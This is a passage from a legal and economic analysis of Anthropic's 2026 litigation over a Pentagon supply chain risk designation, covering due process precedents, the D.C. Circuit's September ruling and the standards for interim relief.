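V is fixed in the model, but a public threat can change it. Thezvi thought that Anthropic might lose a very large fraction of its employees if it reversed course after such a public stand. Understanding AI similarly expected that most companies would give way, but that Amodei's staff would press him to stand firm. An official who threatens a company publicly may increase the harm it would suffer from giving way more than the harm it would suffer from holding out.

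V can also fall. If a company refuses in order to prevent a particular use of AI, the refusal achieves less when a competitor agrees to supply the same thing that evening. OpenAI said that its agreement had secured similar limits, so this may not have happened in February, but any developer weighing a refusal has to consider the possibility. The reputational part of V would remain, and might grow if the company were the only one to refuse.

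The most serious weakness in this calculation is p, the company's estimate of its chance of winning. With V at $130 million and no repayment, the company holds out for a one-month wait if it thinks p is above 75%, and for a six-month wait if it thinks p is above 83%. No lawyer can reliably tell a 75% chance from an 83% chance. Uncertainty about the law can also do as much damage as slow courts. If p is 0.5, holding out costs $255 million even when relief comes after a month, which is more than a two-year wait costs when p is 0.8.

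The conflicting rulings on Anthropic have not reduced that uncertainty. According to CCIA, Judge Henderson warned in her D.C. Circuit dissent that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain risk once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department considers unreasonable. If the full court keeps that reading, a company with a usage policy would have to assume a much lower p under section 4713 than under section 3252.

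A real penalty also has several parts, which can depend on different court cases. Suppose half of the monthly loss depends on one case, with an 80% chance of relief after a month, and half on another, with a 50% chance after seven months. Holding out then costs about $195 million if the company isn't repaid for its losses. But the model overstates the cost of holding out by assuming that a company that loses in court bears the penalty forever, when a new administration or a change in policy could end it. If the penalty would end after three years regardless of the court's decision, the cost of holding out for a six-month wait drops from $145 million to $97 million, and our company holds out instead of giving way.

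Giving way may also lead to further demands. Schelling observed that a concession changes the other side's estimate of how firm a party is and makes its later commitments harder to believe. Suppose that giving way creates a 50% chance of another demand, which would cost the company $40 million. This raises the expected cost of giving way by $20 million, enough to make holding out the better choice at six months. But refusing can also bring further threats, as it did for Anthropic, and it is not obvious which risk is greater.

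A company can also give way partly and call it something else, an option the model leaves out. Schelling thought that a negotiator who needs to retreat will look for a new interpretation of his original commitment, preferably one his opponent can accept. Usage policies leave plenty of room for this. A ban on "mass surveillance" can stay in the policy while the company and its customer quietly agree on a narrow meaning of "mass". Outsiders who count only broken promises would miss this kind of retreat, which is probably the most tempting option for a company whose V is close to C.

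Finally, the monthly loss in the model starts on the first day, before anyone has heard the company's side. This timing comes from the law rather than the economics. If officials had to give notice and hear the company's answer first, some threats would fail before they cost the company anything, and the company would have time to raise money to withstand the rest.

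## When must the government hear a company before penalising it?

American courts first met this problem in cases where the penalties were so heavy that nobody dared to challenge the law by breaking it. In 1907 Minnesota cut the rates that railways could charge. A railway that thought the new rates were unconstitutionally low could, in theory, keep charging the old ones and object when the state prosecuted. But an employee who overcharged a passenger risked up to five years in prison, and few ticket agents would take that risk. Shareholders of the Northern Pacific Railway sued instead, and a federal court ordered Edward Young, Minnesota's Attorney General, not to enforce some of the rates. He went ahead, the court held him in contempt, and he asked the Supreme Court to free him.

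In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to frighten a railroad away from challenging state rates in court were unconstitutional, whether or not the rates were fair, because they had the same effect as forbidding it to go to court. Lawyers today mostly cite the case for another holding, that federal courts can order state officials to stop enforcing an unconstitutional law.

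In *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), Oklahoma's Corporation Commission had decided that a laundry company was a monopoly and limited its prices. The company could get a court to review the order only by disobeying it and appealing against the punishment, a fine of up to $500 for each day of disobedience. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court that review on such terms was inadequate. He added that if the company had reasonable grounds for its challenge, a court could stop the state from collecting the fines that had built up during the case, even if the company lost.

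In the model's terms, Brandeis's remedy cancels the interim loss for anyone with a respectable argument, which is more generous than repaying only those who win. It works because the state has not yet collected the fine, so a judge can cancel it. A supply chain risk designation harms a company by driving away customers and contractors, which leaves a judge no unpaid fine to cancel.

### When can a court's review wait?

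Employees at a non-union coal mine in Wyoming chose two people from the United Mine Workers, neither of whom worked at the mine, to represent them on safety. Federal rules required the company to post their names. The company refused and asked a trial court to block the rule before the government could enforce it, arguing that it would otherwise have to obey an unlawful demand or risk fines of up to $5,000 a day. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the company had to follow the usual route of review by a specialist commission and then an appeals court. The company would not have to pay any fine until both reviews were complete, and posting the names in the meantime would be only a small burden. The Court left room for a different result where obeying was so burdensome, and the penalties so heavy, that forcing a company to choose between them would be unconstitutional.

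*Sackett v. EPA* (2012) came closer to that. Michael and Chantell Sackett had filled part of a lot in Idaho with dirt and rock to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency sent them an order stating that the lot contained protected wetlands and telling them to restore it. The agency refused their request for a hearing. The government argued that they could not sue either and had to wait for the agency to sue them, while their potential fines grew by as much as $75,000 a day. All nine justices held that the Sacketts could challenge the order immediately. It had taken the couple more than four years to win the right to start their case. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, so it did not have to decide what the Constitution required.

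The Federal Trade Commission brought a case before one of its in-house judges against Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, over its purchase of a competitor. Axon argued that these judges were unconstitutionally insulated from the President. Normally it would have had to finish the proceeding and raise this argument on appeal. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let it sue first, because the harm was the proceeding itself, which an appeals court could not undo afterwards. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion kept the exception narrow, so the expense and disruption of a long proceeding would not be enough to qualify.

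Anthropic's position in March 2026 was better than the Sacketts' in one way, since it could go to court immediately and did so five days after the letters arrived. It was worse than the mining company's because Anthropic's penalty took effect before any review. These cases establish when a court must hear a company, but they leave open whether the official must hear it before imposing a penalty.

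### How courts decide who gets a prior hearing

Whether the government must hear a company first depends on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law". The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials reviewed George Eldridge's file, told him in writing that they thought the disability for which he received benefits had ended, and invited him to reply in writing. He did, but they stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing later, with back payments if he won, but a decision usually took more than a year.

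The Supreme Court weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake that a better one would catch, and what the better procedure would cost the government. It decided that Eldridge was not entitled to an in-person hearing before the payments stopped. The promise of back payments was an important reason for this decision. In the model's terms, Eldridge's r was close to 1, apart from interest. But Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost its house to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession. Back payments would not have reversed either loss. The government also gave Eldridge its reasons and read his answer before it acted, which it did not do for Anthropic.

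Courts use the same test when the government cites national security, and they have sometimes required it to hear the other side before acting. In 1999 the State Department designated the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group with an office in Washington, as an alias of a foreign terrorist organisation. The group had no warning. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the Department should have given the group notice, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before designating it. The Department could skip these steps only by showing a particular need to do so in that case. But the court left the designation in force while the Department held the hearing.

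*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) is closer to Anthropic's case because it involved an ordinary business. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a naval training area. President Obama ordered it to sell them within 90 days. Ralls had made its case to the committee that advised him, but nobody had told it what the evidence was. Almost two years after the order, the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had been entitled to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it before losing its property.

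The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, treated a similar lapse more leniently in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity and designated it for supporting terrorism, without properly explaining its reasons or providing a summary of the classified evidence. The court found that this violated due process, but also that the violation was harmless because the charity could not have escaped designation even with proper notice. So by 2026 a company had a fairly good claim to a hearing before a security designation, but a court that upheld the claim might still leave the designation in place.

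A supplier also has to show that it has an interest the Constitution protects. Nobody is entitled to a future government contract, but a company does have a protected interest in pursuing its trade without the government damaging its reputation. The D.C. Circuit recognised that interest in *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980). Military buyers had turned down a dairy company because they considered it dishonest, without telling it why. The court held that the government must tell a supplier about such charges in time for it to answer them. A public finding that a company endangers national security would seem to harm the same interest.

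### The ordinary way to bar a contractor

Federal agencies have a standard procedure, called debarment, for excluding suppliers they can't trust. Under the long-standing rules of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the agency sends the company a notice with its reasons, and the company has 30 days to respond. If important facts are in dispute and no court has already settled them, the company can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The agency must then prove its case on the balance of the evidence. Debarment should generally last no more than three years, and agencies may use it only to protect the government, not to punish. Typical grounds are fraud, bribery and serious breaches of a contract, and they don't include refusing to sign one.

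These protections are weaker at the start than they sound. A company becomes ineligible for new contracts on the day it receives the notice, before it has responded. Agencies can also suspend a company first and hear it afterwards when they have adequate evidence and an immediate need. It is therefore normal in American procurement law for the government to act before hearing the company. The company can still count on a serious hearing soon afterwards, with rules of proof and a time limit.

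Sections 3252 and 4713 reduce this protection for supply chain threats. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes section 3252 as a tailored power to override the usual contracting process for the most sensitive military systems. Section 4713 gives suppliers more protection. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers, and then notice to the supplier. In urgent cases, the agency can delay that notice.

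| Procedure | Warning before the exclusion | Chance to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debarment | Notice with reasons, but new contracts stop the same day | 30 days to reply, and a hearing with witnesses if key facts are in dispute |
| Ordinary suspension | None required | 30 days to reply afterwards |
| Section 3252 | None required | None provided |
| Section 4713, normal route | Notice, with reasons as far as security allows | 30 days to reply before the decision |
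| Section 4713, urgent route | None required | As soon as practicable after the agency has dealt with the emergency |

The Department used the urgent route. If it had sent a normal notice on 27 February, Anthropic would have had until 29 March to reply. On 6 March the Department's Chief Information Officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's account of the September ruling. It is hard to see why the Department could leave a danger in military systems for up to six months but could not wait one month for an answer. Its best response is that it needed to stop contractors at once from building Claude into more systems. That would explain an immediate freeze on new work, but a notice of ordinary debarment has roughly the same effect.

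Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, also observed that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. An ordinary debarment would probably have failed for lack of grounds, but terminating the agreement or declining to renew it required no finding about Anthropic.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided in September

The ruling of 25 September depended first on what counts as a supply chain risk. The definition in section 4713 covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the key words their dictionary meanings, reading "manipulate" as to control skilfully and "deny", CCIA reports, as "to decline to grant or allow". Anthropic controls what Claude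 does through training, and in doing so declines to allow some uses. The majority said that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

This also dealt with Anthropic's best factual point, that it has no back door or "kill switch" for a model running on the Department's systems. The majority accepted that the Department could keep an old version that Anthropic could not touch, but thought that it could not be expected to use AI systems "trapped in amber" and that each new version would come with whatever behaviour Anthropic had trained into it. The D.C. Circuit cited Claude's past refusals of government requests and the dispute over its use in a live military operation as evidence that the risk was real.

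At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had already shown that they worried as much about AI's unpredictability as about anything Anthropic might do on purpose. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reasonable worry for a military customer, but it applies to every large language model on the market, including those the Department bought instead, so it can't by itself explain why Anthropic was the risk.

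The statute also requires the Secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority applied both requirements with considerable deference. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. An agency can nearly always say that a full ban is quicker than a narrow one. If that is enough, the requirement to consider less intrusive measures will rarely protect anyone.

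The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Department excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its advocacy. On this view, the Constitution protects Anthropic when it argues for the two limits but not when it insists on them in a contract. Insisting on them matters more to the credibility of a safety commitment than arguing for them, because people who rely on the promise need the company to keep it.

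Finally, Anthropic objected to the lack of notice, arguing that the Department had claimed an emergency to avoid hearing it first. The majority did not need to decide whether there had been an emergency under the statute, because it held that any error was harmless. The Department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. Because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped it. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, but there it did rely on the need for speed, which it held entitled the Department to give notice and a chance to respond after the exclusion.

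Judge Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition of supply chain risk. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes her. On that reading, the definition does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She added that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

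The text gives some support to each reading. Courts often give a general word at the end of a list a meaning similar to the words before it, which favours Henderson. On the other side, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary". The majority relied on this difference between the statutes when it said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about section 3252. The breadth of the majority's reading seems hardest to defend. It would also cover a database program that locks out the hundred-and-first user of a hundred-user licence, because that program exercises skilful control so as to decline to allow something. The majority would have to answer that a Secretary would never find a ban in such a case necessary for national security, which leaves suppliers dependent on his judgement.

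### Can a hearing after the penalty replace one before it?

Courts normally let a government decision stand despite a procedural mistake if the mistake made no difference. Otherwise the agency would have to repeat its work only to reach the same result. This rule is hard to apply when the mistake is a missing hearing, because the court has to work out what difference the hearing would have made. In *Al Haramain*, the judges reviewed the evidence themselves and decided that the charity would have lost. In Anthropic's case, the majority inferred that a hearing would have made no difference from the fact that Hegseth later turned the company down.

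That is weak evidence of what he would have done if Anthropic had answered before he committed himself. By June he had publicly announced that the decision was final, his Department had spent three months removing Claude, and government lawyers were defending the designation in two courts. Reversing it would have conceded both cases to Anthropic. The 3 June refusal also came after the D.C. Circuit heard argument on 19 May, when the judges' questions gave Hegseth some reason to expect to win.

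An earlier hearing might also have corrected a factual mistake. Michael dropped his warning that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation once he had seen the company's evidence. If the Department had asked first, it could have seen that evidence before it told every defence contractor that Anthropic was a danger. The *Mathews* test gives weight to this kind of avoidable mistake. But correcting it did not change the outcome, because the Department then won with its argument about future versions.

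The D.C. Circuit has been stricter about skipped hearings in a related area. Before an agency issues a general regulation, it must usually publish a proposal and invite comments. In *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative v. Veneman* (2002), the Department of Agriculture had skipped this step before paying growers to destroy part of their crop. The court refused to call the omission harmless while there was any doubt about its effect. Otherwise, agencies could ignore the requirement whenever nobody could later prove that a comment would have changed the decision. But the court left the programme in place because the growers had already ploughed up the crop. "The egg has been scrambled," it wrote. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic did get an individual hearing, though a late one, with the evidence in front of it.

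The September holding lets an agency act first under section 4713 with little risk. If the emergency is real, skipping the notice is lawful. If it isn't, the agency can hold a hearing a few weeks later and reject what the company says, and the courts will treat the omission as harmless. The agency faces a serious risk only if it never holds that hearing, or if a court suspends the measure before the hearing is over. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the opposite view of the lack of notice when it suspended the section 3252 designation, but it has no authority over section 4713.

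The value of a prior hearing to the company depends on whether the official is open to persuasion. In the model's example where relief takes six months and nothing is repaid, holding out costs the company $145 million. A month's notice with no chance of changing the official's mind saves it only about $3 million, by postponing the losses. If the company has a one-in-ten chance of persuading him during that month, the cost of holding out drops to about $128 million, and a company that values its commitment at $130 million keeps it. If it gets the same chance three months after the penalty starts, the cost is about $134 million and the company gives way. If officials are harder to persuade once they have acted, and the chance at the later hearing falls to one in fifty, the cost rises to $143 million. The gap between early and late hearings is small in this example, and most of it comes from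 the official's openness rather than the timing. On 27 February, with a public deadline passed and the President already committed, Hegseth was probably almost impossible to persuade.

### When there is no time to ask first

The Supreme Court decided *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* in 1908, the same year as *Ex parte Young*. City inspectors had demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they believed to be rotten, and the warehouse wanted a hearing before it gave them up. The Court held that the city could seize and destroy bad food without a hearing first. If the inspectors were wrong, the owner could sue them afterwards.

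The same reasoning applies to military software. An agency that finds sabotage in a supplier's code can't spend 30 days exchanging letters while the code keeps running, and a hostile supplier could use the warning to do more damage or hide what it had done. Congress wrote the urgent route into section 4713 for this purpose. The agency may not know when it decides whether the supplier is a saboteur or a principled company, and officials who expect judges to second-guess every claim of urgency may hesitate when they need to act quickly. If a court struck down an exclusion purely for lack of notice, the agency might also have to let a supplier it sincerely distrusts back into its systems while it completed the notice process.

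I would not dismiss any of this — but it supports the exception for real emergencies much better than it supports the harmless-error holding.

The holding matters only when the agency had no real emergency, since an agency with one has done nothing wrong. Instead of reinstating the supplier, judges can also take the milder step of finding that the agency broke the law but leaving the exclusion in force while it holds a proper hearing, as the D.C. Circuit did for the Iranian exile group. This poses little security risk, and it puts on record that the emergency was not genuine. The Chicago case also differs from Anthropic's because the owner of good poultry could sue for its value, while a wrongly designated supplier has to get past sovereign immunity.

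### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic's petition of 13 October challenges the ruling on all four points. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. On the issue of notice, Anthropic argues that Hegseth invoked urgency "in a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority was wrong to excuse this as harmless.

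Anthropic complains that it received less due process than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". That fairly describes the 2001 case, which required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need to skip it, and one sentence about urgency does little to show that need. But a terrorist designation freezes a group's money and makes it a crime to support the group. Under *Mathews*, people who stand to lose more are entitled to more procedure, so the majority could accept the earlier case and still allow less procedure for a supplier losing business. *Ralls* is the more awkward precedent for the government, because there the court required prior disclosure for a purely commercial loss, even though the President himself had judged the matter a threat to national security. But Ralls already owned its wind farms, whereas much of what Anthropic lost was business it had only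 hoped to win.

The free speech argument relies on Hegseth's announcement of the designation, in which he condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", "defective altruism" and "ideology". Anthropic says that the majority found no retaliatory motive despite these words, while the California court found direct evidence of one behind the parallel designation. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, so it would be odd if his motives differed. Both courts could still be right on the law if he had mixed motives and would have excluded Anthropic over the contract term alone.

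Legal commentators have concentrated on the definition. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the record of what Congress said points to a different kind of threat. CCIA, whose members include technology companies with an interest in the outcome, argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. Former CIA Director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government before the September ruling. The imbalance shows how worried suppliers and former officials are, but it is a poor predictor of how judges will vote.

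The notice question could easily go undecided. Henderson did not write about it, and most of the criticism since has been about the meaning of "manipulate". If the full court rehears the case and adopts her definition, section 4713 will not cover Anthropic, and the judges will not need to decide whether the Department should have heard the company first. The next supplier designated without warning would then have to litigate that question from the beginning, with the penalty already in force.

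## When will a court suspend a penalty while the case is decided?

A judge who thinks a penalty is probably unlawful can suspend it long before the case is over. The fastest way is a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can issue within hours. In an emergency, the judge can issue one before the government has answered, but that order lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. In 2025 judges granted restraining orders to law firms that President Trump had penalised, in some cases on the day the firm sued.

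Anthropic asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for a restraining order on 9 March 2026. Judge Lin held a conference the next day and decided to treat the request instead as one for a preliminary injunction, which can last until final judgment but normally requires evidence from both sides. The court explained in its March order that it wanted a fuller record and that the government needed time to respond. The government filed its evidence on 17 March, Anthropic replied on 20 March, and Michael submitted a last declaration on the morning of the hearing, 24 March. The judge ruled on 26 March.

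Anthropic bore the penalty for those two and a half weeks, but the wait also helped its case. The government had to produce Michael's memorandum, Anthropic could answer it, and the government's lawyer admitted in open court that Hegseth's ban on contractors had no legal effect. A judge ruling on 10 March would have had little except Anthropic's account to go on, and the government would probably have had better grounds for asking a higher court to step in at once.

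A court can use an injunction to order particular people to do or not do something, or a stay pending review to suspend the decision that gives those people their authority. Section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act gives courts a similar power to postpone an agency's action "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury". The President is not an agency under that Act, so Anthropic could use section 705 against the designation and Hegseth's post but not against the President's order. Anthropic asked for both kinds of relief. To stop the President's order, the judge prohibited seventeen named agencies from carrying it out. She left out the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic had no evidence that it had done anything to implement the ban.

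### The two tests

The usual test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups said that sonar used in US Navy training off southern California injured whales and other marine mammals, and the lower courts had restricted its use. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show four things: that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit had required only a possibility of irreparable harm when the legal case was strong, which the Supreme Court said was too lenient.

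The Court then lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. The justices thought the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the whales, even if that harm was real and irreparable. So a strong legal case and irreparable harm may not be enough when the military is on the other side.

*Nken v. Holder* (2009) sets the test for a stay. Jean Marc Nken, who had been denied asylum, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. The Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to win, whether he will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. The first two questions matter most. The last two merge when the government is the opponent, because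 the government is supposed to represent the public interest. Courts now merge them in injunction cases too.

The Court also held in *Nken* that deportation is not automatically irreparable, since people who win their cases can come back. It relied on the government's assurance that officials helped them return. In 2012 the government told the Court that this assurance had not accurately described its practice. Whether a harm is irreparable depends on what a later court could do about it, and judges who have to decide quickly may have only the government's account to rely on.

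### When is lost money irreparable?

A company that loses money because of an unlawful act can usually sue to recover it later, with interest. Courts therefore seldom treat financial loss as a reason to step in before deciding the case. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a probationary employee of the General Services Administration asked to keep her job while she challenged the way the agency was dismissing her. The Supreme Court said that a temporary loss of income, which she could later recover, was not normally irreparable harm, and that the damage to her reputation also fell well short of that standard.

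The D.C. Circuit recognised an exception in *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985) for losses that threaten the existence of the business. That would cover a company that runs out of cash before it can win, but not a large company whose losses are serious but survivable.

A company's losses are irreparable if sovereign immunity prevents it from recovering them from the government, because a later judgment cannot make them good. The D.C. Circuit applied this reasoning in *In re NTE Connecticut* (2022), when it temporarily blocked a regulator's decision that would have kept a planned power plant out of an electricity auction. Both courts in Anthropic's cases also accepted it. In San Francisco, the government suggested that Anthropic could sue for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. The judge replied that Anthropic was challenging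 policies that excluded it from government work, not enforcing a contract, and that the claims court could not hear such a case or award damages for it.

Taken literally, this would make almost any loss caused by a federal agency irreparable, however small. Some trial judges in Washington have therefore required the loss to be serious for the business concerned. Anthropic had little difficulty meeting that requirement in March, when its chief financial officer projected that it could lose hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

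r and T are therefore connected in the model of the company's choice. A company that can recover nothing stands to lose the most from a long wait, but it also has a better argument for shortening it. The D.C. Circuit's April order shows how much that argument can achieve.

### Two orders, thirteen days apart

Judge Lin first found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had retaliated against it for its public statements, denied it proper notice, and exceeded its powers under section 3252. Some of the defects were easy to establish from the government's own papers. The Department's rules require the Under Secretary for Intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who had a different job, wrote it. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the task, but the Department had not changed the rule. Congress also requires the Secretary to tell its committees which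 less intrusive measures he considered. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's six letters to the committees did not discuss any.

The judge followed Ninth Circuit cases holding that a violation of constitutional rights is itself irreparable harm. She also counted the damage to Anthropic's reputation and customer relationships, and the money it could not recover. The government warned of sabotage by a hostile supplier. She answered that the injunction did not expose the Department to that danger, because the Department could still stop using Claude.

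A party that wins an injunction normally has to post a bond in case the court should not have restrained the other side. The government wanted a bond because the order might make it spend money on technology it did not want. The judge set the amount at $100 because the order did not require anyone to buy anything. Anthropic did not object to the seven-day delay, which gave the government time to seek emergency relief from the appeals court.

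On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit instead based its decision on the balance of harms. The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult", found almost no precedent on them, and declined to say who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm because it could not recover its losses. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war, and refused the stay. The decision is structured like *Winter*, where military needs also settled the matter before the Court reached the legal questions.

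Blanche, the acting Attorney General, called the D.C. Circuit's ruling a resounding victory. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* pointed out that the judges had not approved the designation and had granted Anthropic's alternative request for a fast decision. Still, the designation stayed in force throughout the expedited case.

The two courts were considering different measures, so their different rulings do not show that one believed Anthropic and the other believed the Pentagon. The California case included a government-wide ban and Hegseth's threat to every company that did business with the military, while the Washington case concerned only work for the Department. The California injunction had also been in force for six days by 8 April, so much of the harm that had alarmed Judge Lin had already stopped. That made "relatively contained"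 a fairer description of the remaining harm than it would have been in early March.

The two statutes also define a supply chain risk differently. Judge Lin had heard the government's lawyer concede several points in person, whereas the Washington judges decided the request from written filings. *Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the two orders do not conflict on the law, and that the courts disagree over how much weight to give each side's interests.

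Part of that disagreement is about deference. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it does not lightly override the Department's judgments on national security. Judge Lin quoted the Supreme Court's warning that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and she asked whether the evidence supported each claim of danger. The other part is about how a stay would have affected the military. The D.C. Circuit thought it would force the Department to prolong its use of Claude, "whether directly or through contractors". National Review disputed this, arguing that the case was about whether Hegseth could validly label Anthropic a risk and that a stay would not have obliged anyone to use its models.

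That criticism is right about the Department's direct use of Claude, since everyone agreed that the Department could have ended its own contracts with Anthropic whether or not the designation was in force. It is less convincing about contractors. The section 3252 designation was already suspended, so section 4713 was the Department's remaining legal basis for keeping Claude out of its contractors' work, and a stay would have removed that too. The Department might have renegotiated its contracts one at a time, but that would have been slow. The United States was also at war with Iran, although a cease-fire had begun by the time National Review's column appeared.

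The government also suggested that the law sending section 4713 cases to the D.C. Circuit does not allow that court to grant a stay at all. In April the judges refused the stay for other reasons and left this question undecided. If a later court accepts the argument, any company designated under section 4713 will have to wait until the final ruling for relief, however strong its case. The final ruling took 210 days in Anthropic's case, which the court had agreed to expedite.

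### Does holding out weaken the claim to urgent help?

Anthropic told both courts that it was being punished for its speech as well as losing money. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded that this made the case more urgent, because Anthropic had not shown that its speech "has been chilled during the pendency of this litigation". The judges therefore treated the continuing effects of any retaliation as financial. They also thought that a hearing, which Anthropic had not been given, would be valuable to the company only as a way of keeping profitable contracts.

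Judge Lin had taken the opposite view thirteen days earlier, writing that a company can get an injunction by showing that a penalty would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, even if the company itself has not "succumbed to the chilling effects." The government had not disputed that this penalty would deter such a person.

Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the companies that keep their commitments most firmly would have the weakest claim that their speech needs urgent protection. When a company holds out and is penalized, its refusal to give in is evidence that it has lost only money. A company that gives in could show that the threat had silenced it, but it would probably have no penalty left to suspend.

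The D.C. Circuit's approach is defensible. Judge Lin's rule comes from cases about whether officials broke the law. In those cases, the Ninth Circuit uses a hypothetical person of ordinary firmness so that officials don't escape liability merely because they picked an unusually stubborn victim. Interim relief depends instead on whether something will happen before judgment that the judgment cannot repair. If Anthropic was going to keep speaking anyway, a stay in April would not have led it to speak more. The D.C. Circuit has for decades required evidence of a present or threatened effect on speech in interim-relief cases.

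But this reasoning covers only the company that sued. Officials who penalise one developer may be warning the rest, who can go quiet without ever going to court. In San Francisco, 37 people who work on AI told Judge Lin that the government's actions were chilling professional debate about the technology's risks, and a group of investors made a similar complaint. The judge counted this as harm to the public interest. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington. The D.C. Circuit accepted it but did not discuss the effect on other people's speech when explaining why it refused the stay.

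The practical damage to Anthropic's case was also smaller than it might seem, because the D.C. Circuit still found irreparable harm on the ground that Anthropic could not recover its money. The finding about speech mattered at the final step, when the judges weighed the needs of an army at war against one company's revenue, because a continuing injury to free speech would have been harder to outweigh.

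A company could try to fix this by collecting evidence that it had held back from speaking, such as an essay it postponed or an interview its chief executive turned down. It could do this without changing its usage policy, so its promise about surveillance or weapons would remain in place. But it would be admitting in a public court file that pressure works on it, which could make it harder to convince people that it will withstand pressure.

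Proving financial harm creates a similar problem. On 5 March Amodei publicly assured customers that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them. He had good reason to, since frightened customers were a large part of the harm. The D.C. Circuit cited the statement as a reason to doubt the size of Anthropic's losses. It also cited his message to staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store, along with a trade publication's remark that the lost $200 million contract might be excellent marketing. The evidence of popularity appears in the order's paragraph on how much money Anthropic stood to lose, although Lee and colleagues think the court used it only to discount the claim about speech.

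A company asking a court to suspend a penalty has to convince the judge that the penalty will seriously harm it, while reassuring customers that it will be fine. Anthropic largely managed both in San Francisco, where the ban was so broad that reassuring customers could prevent only some of the harm. Doing both is harder when the penalty is narrower.

### Earlier fights over Pentagon labels

Before 2026, most companies that sued the Pentagon over a national security label were Chinese. Their cases show how long judges take to suspend such a label and what persuades them to do it, though the cases did not involve safety commitments.

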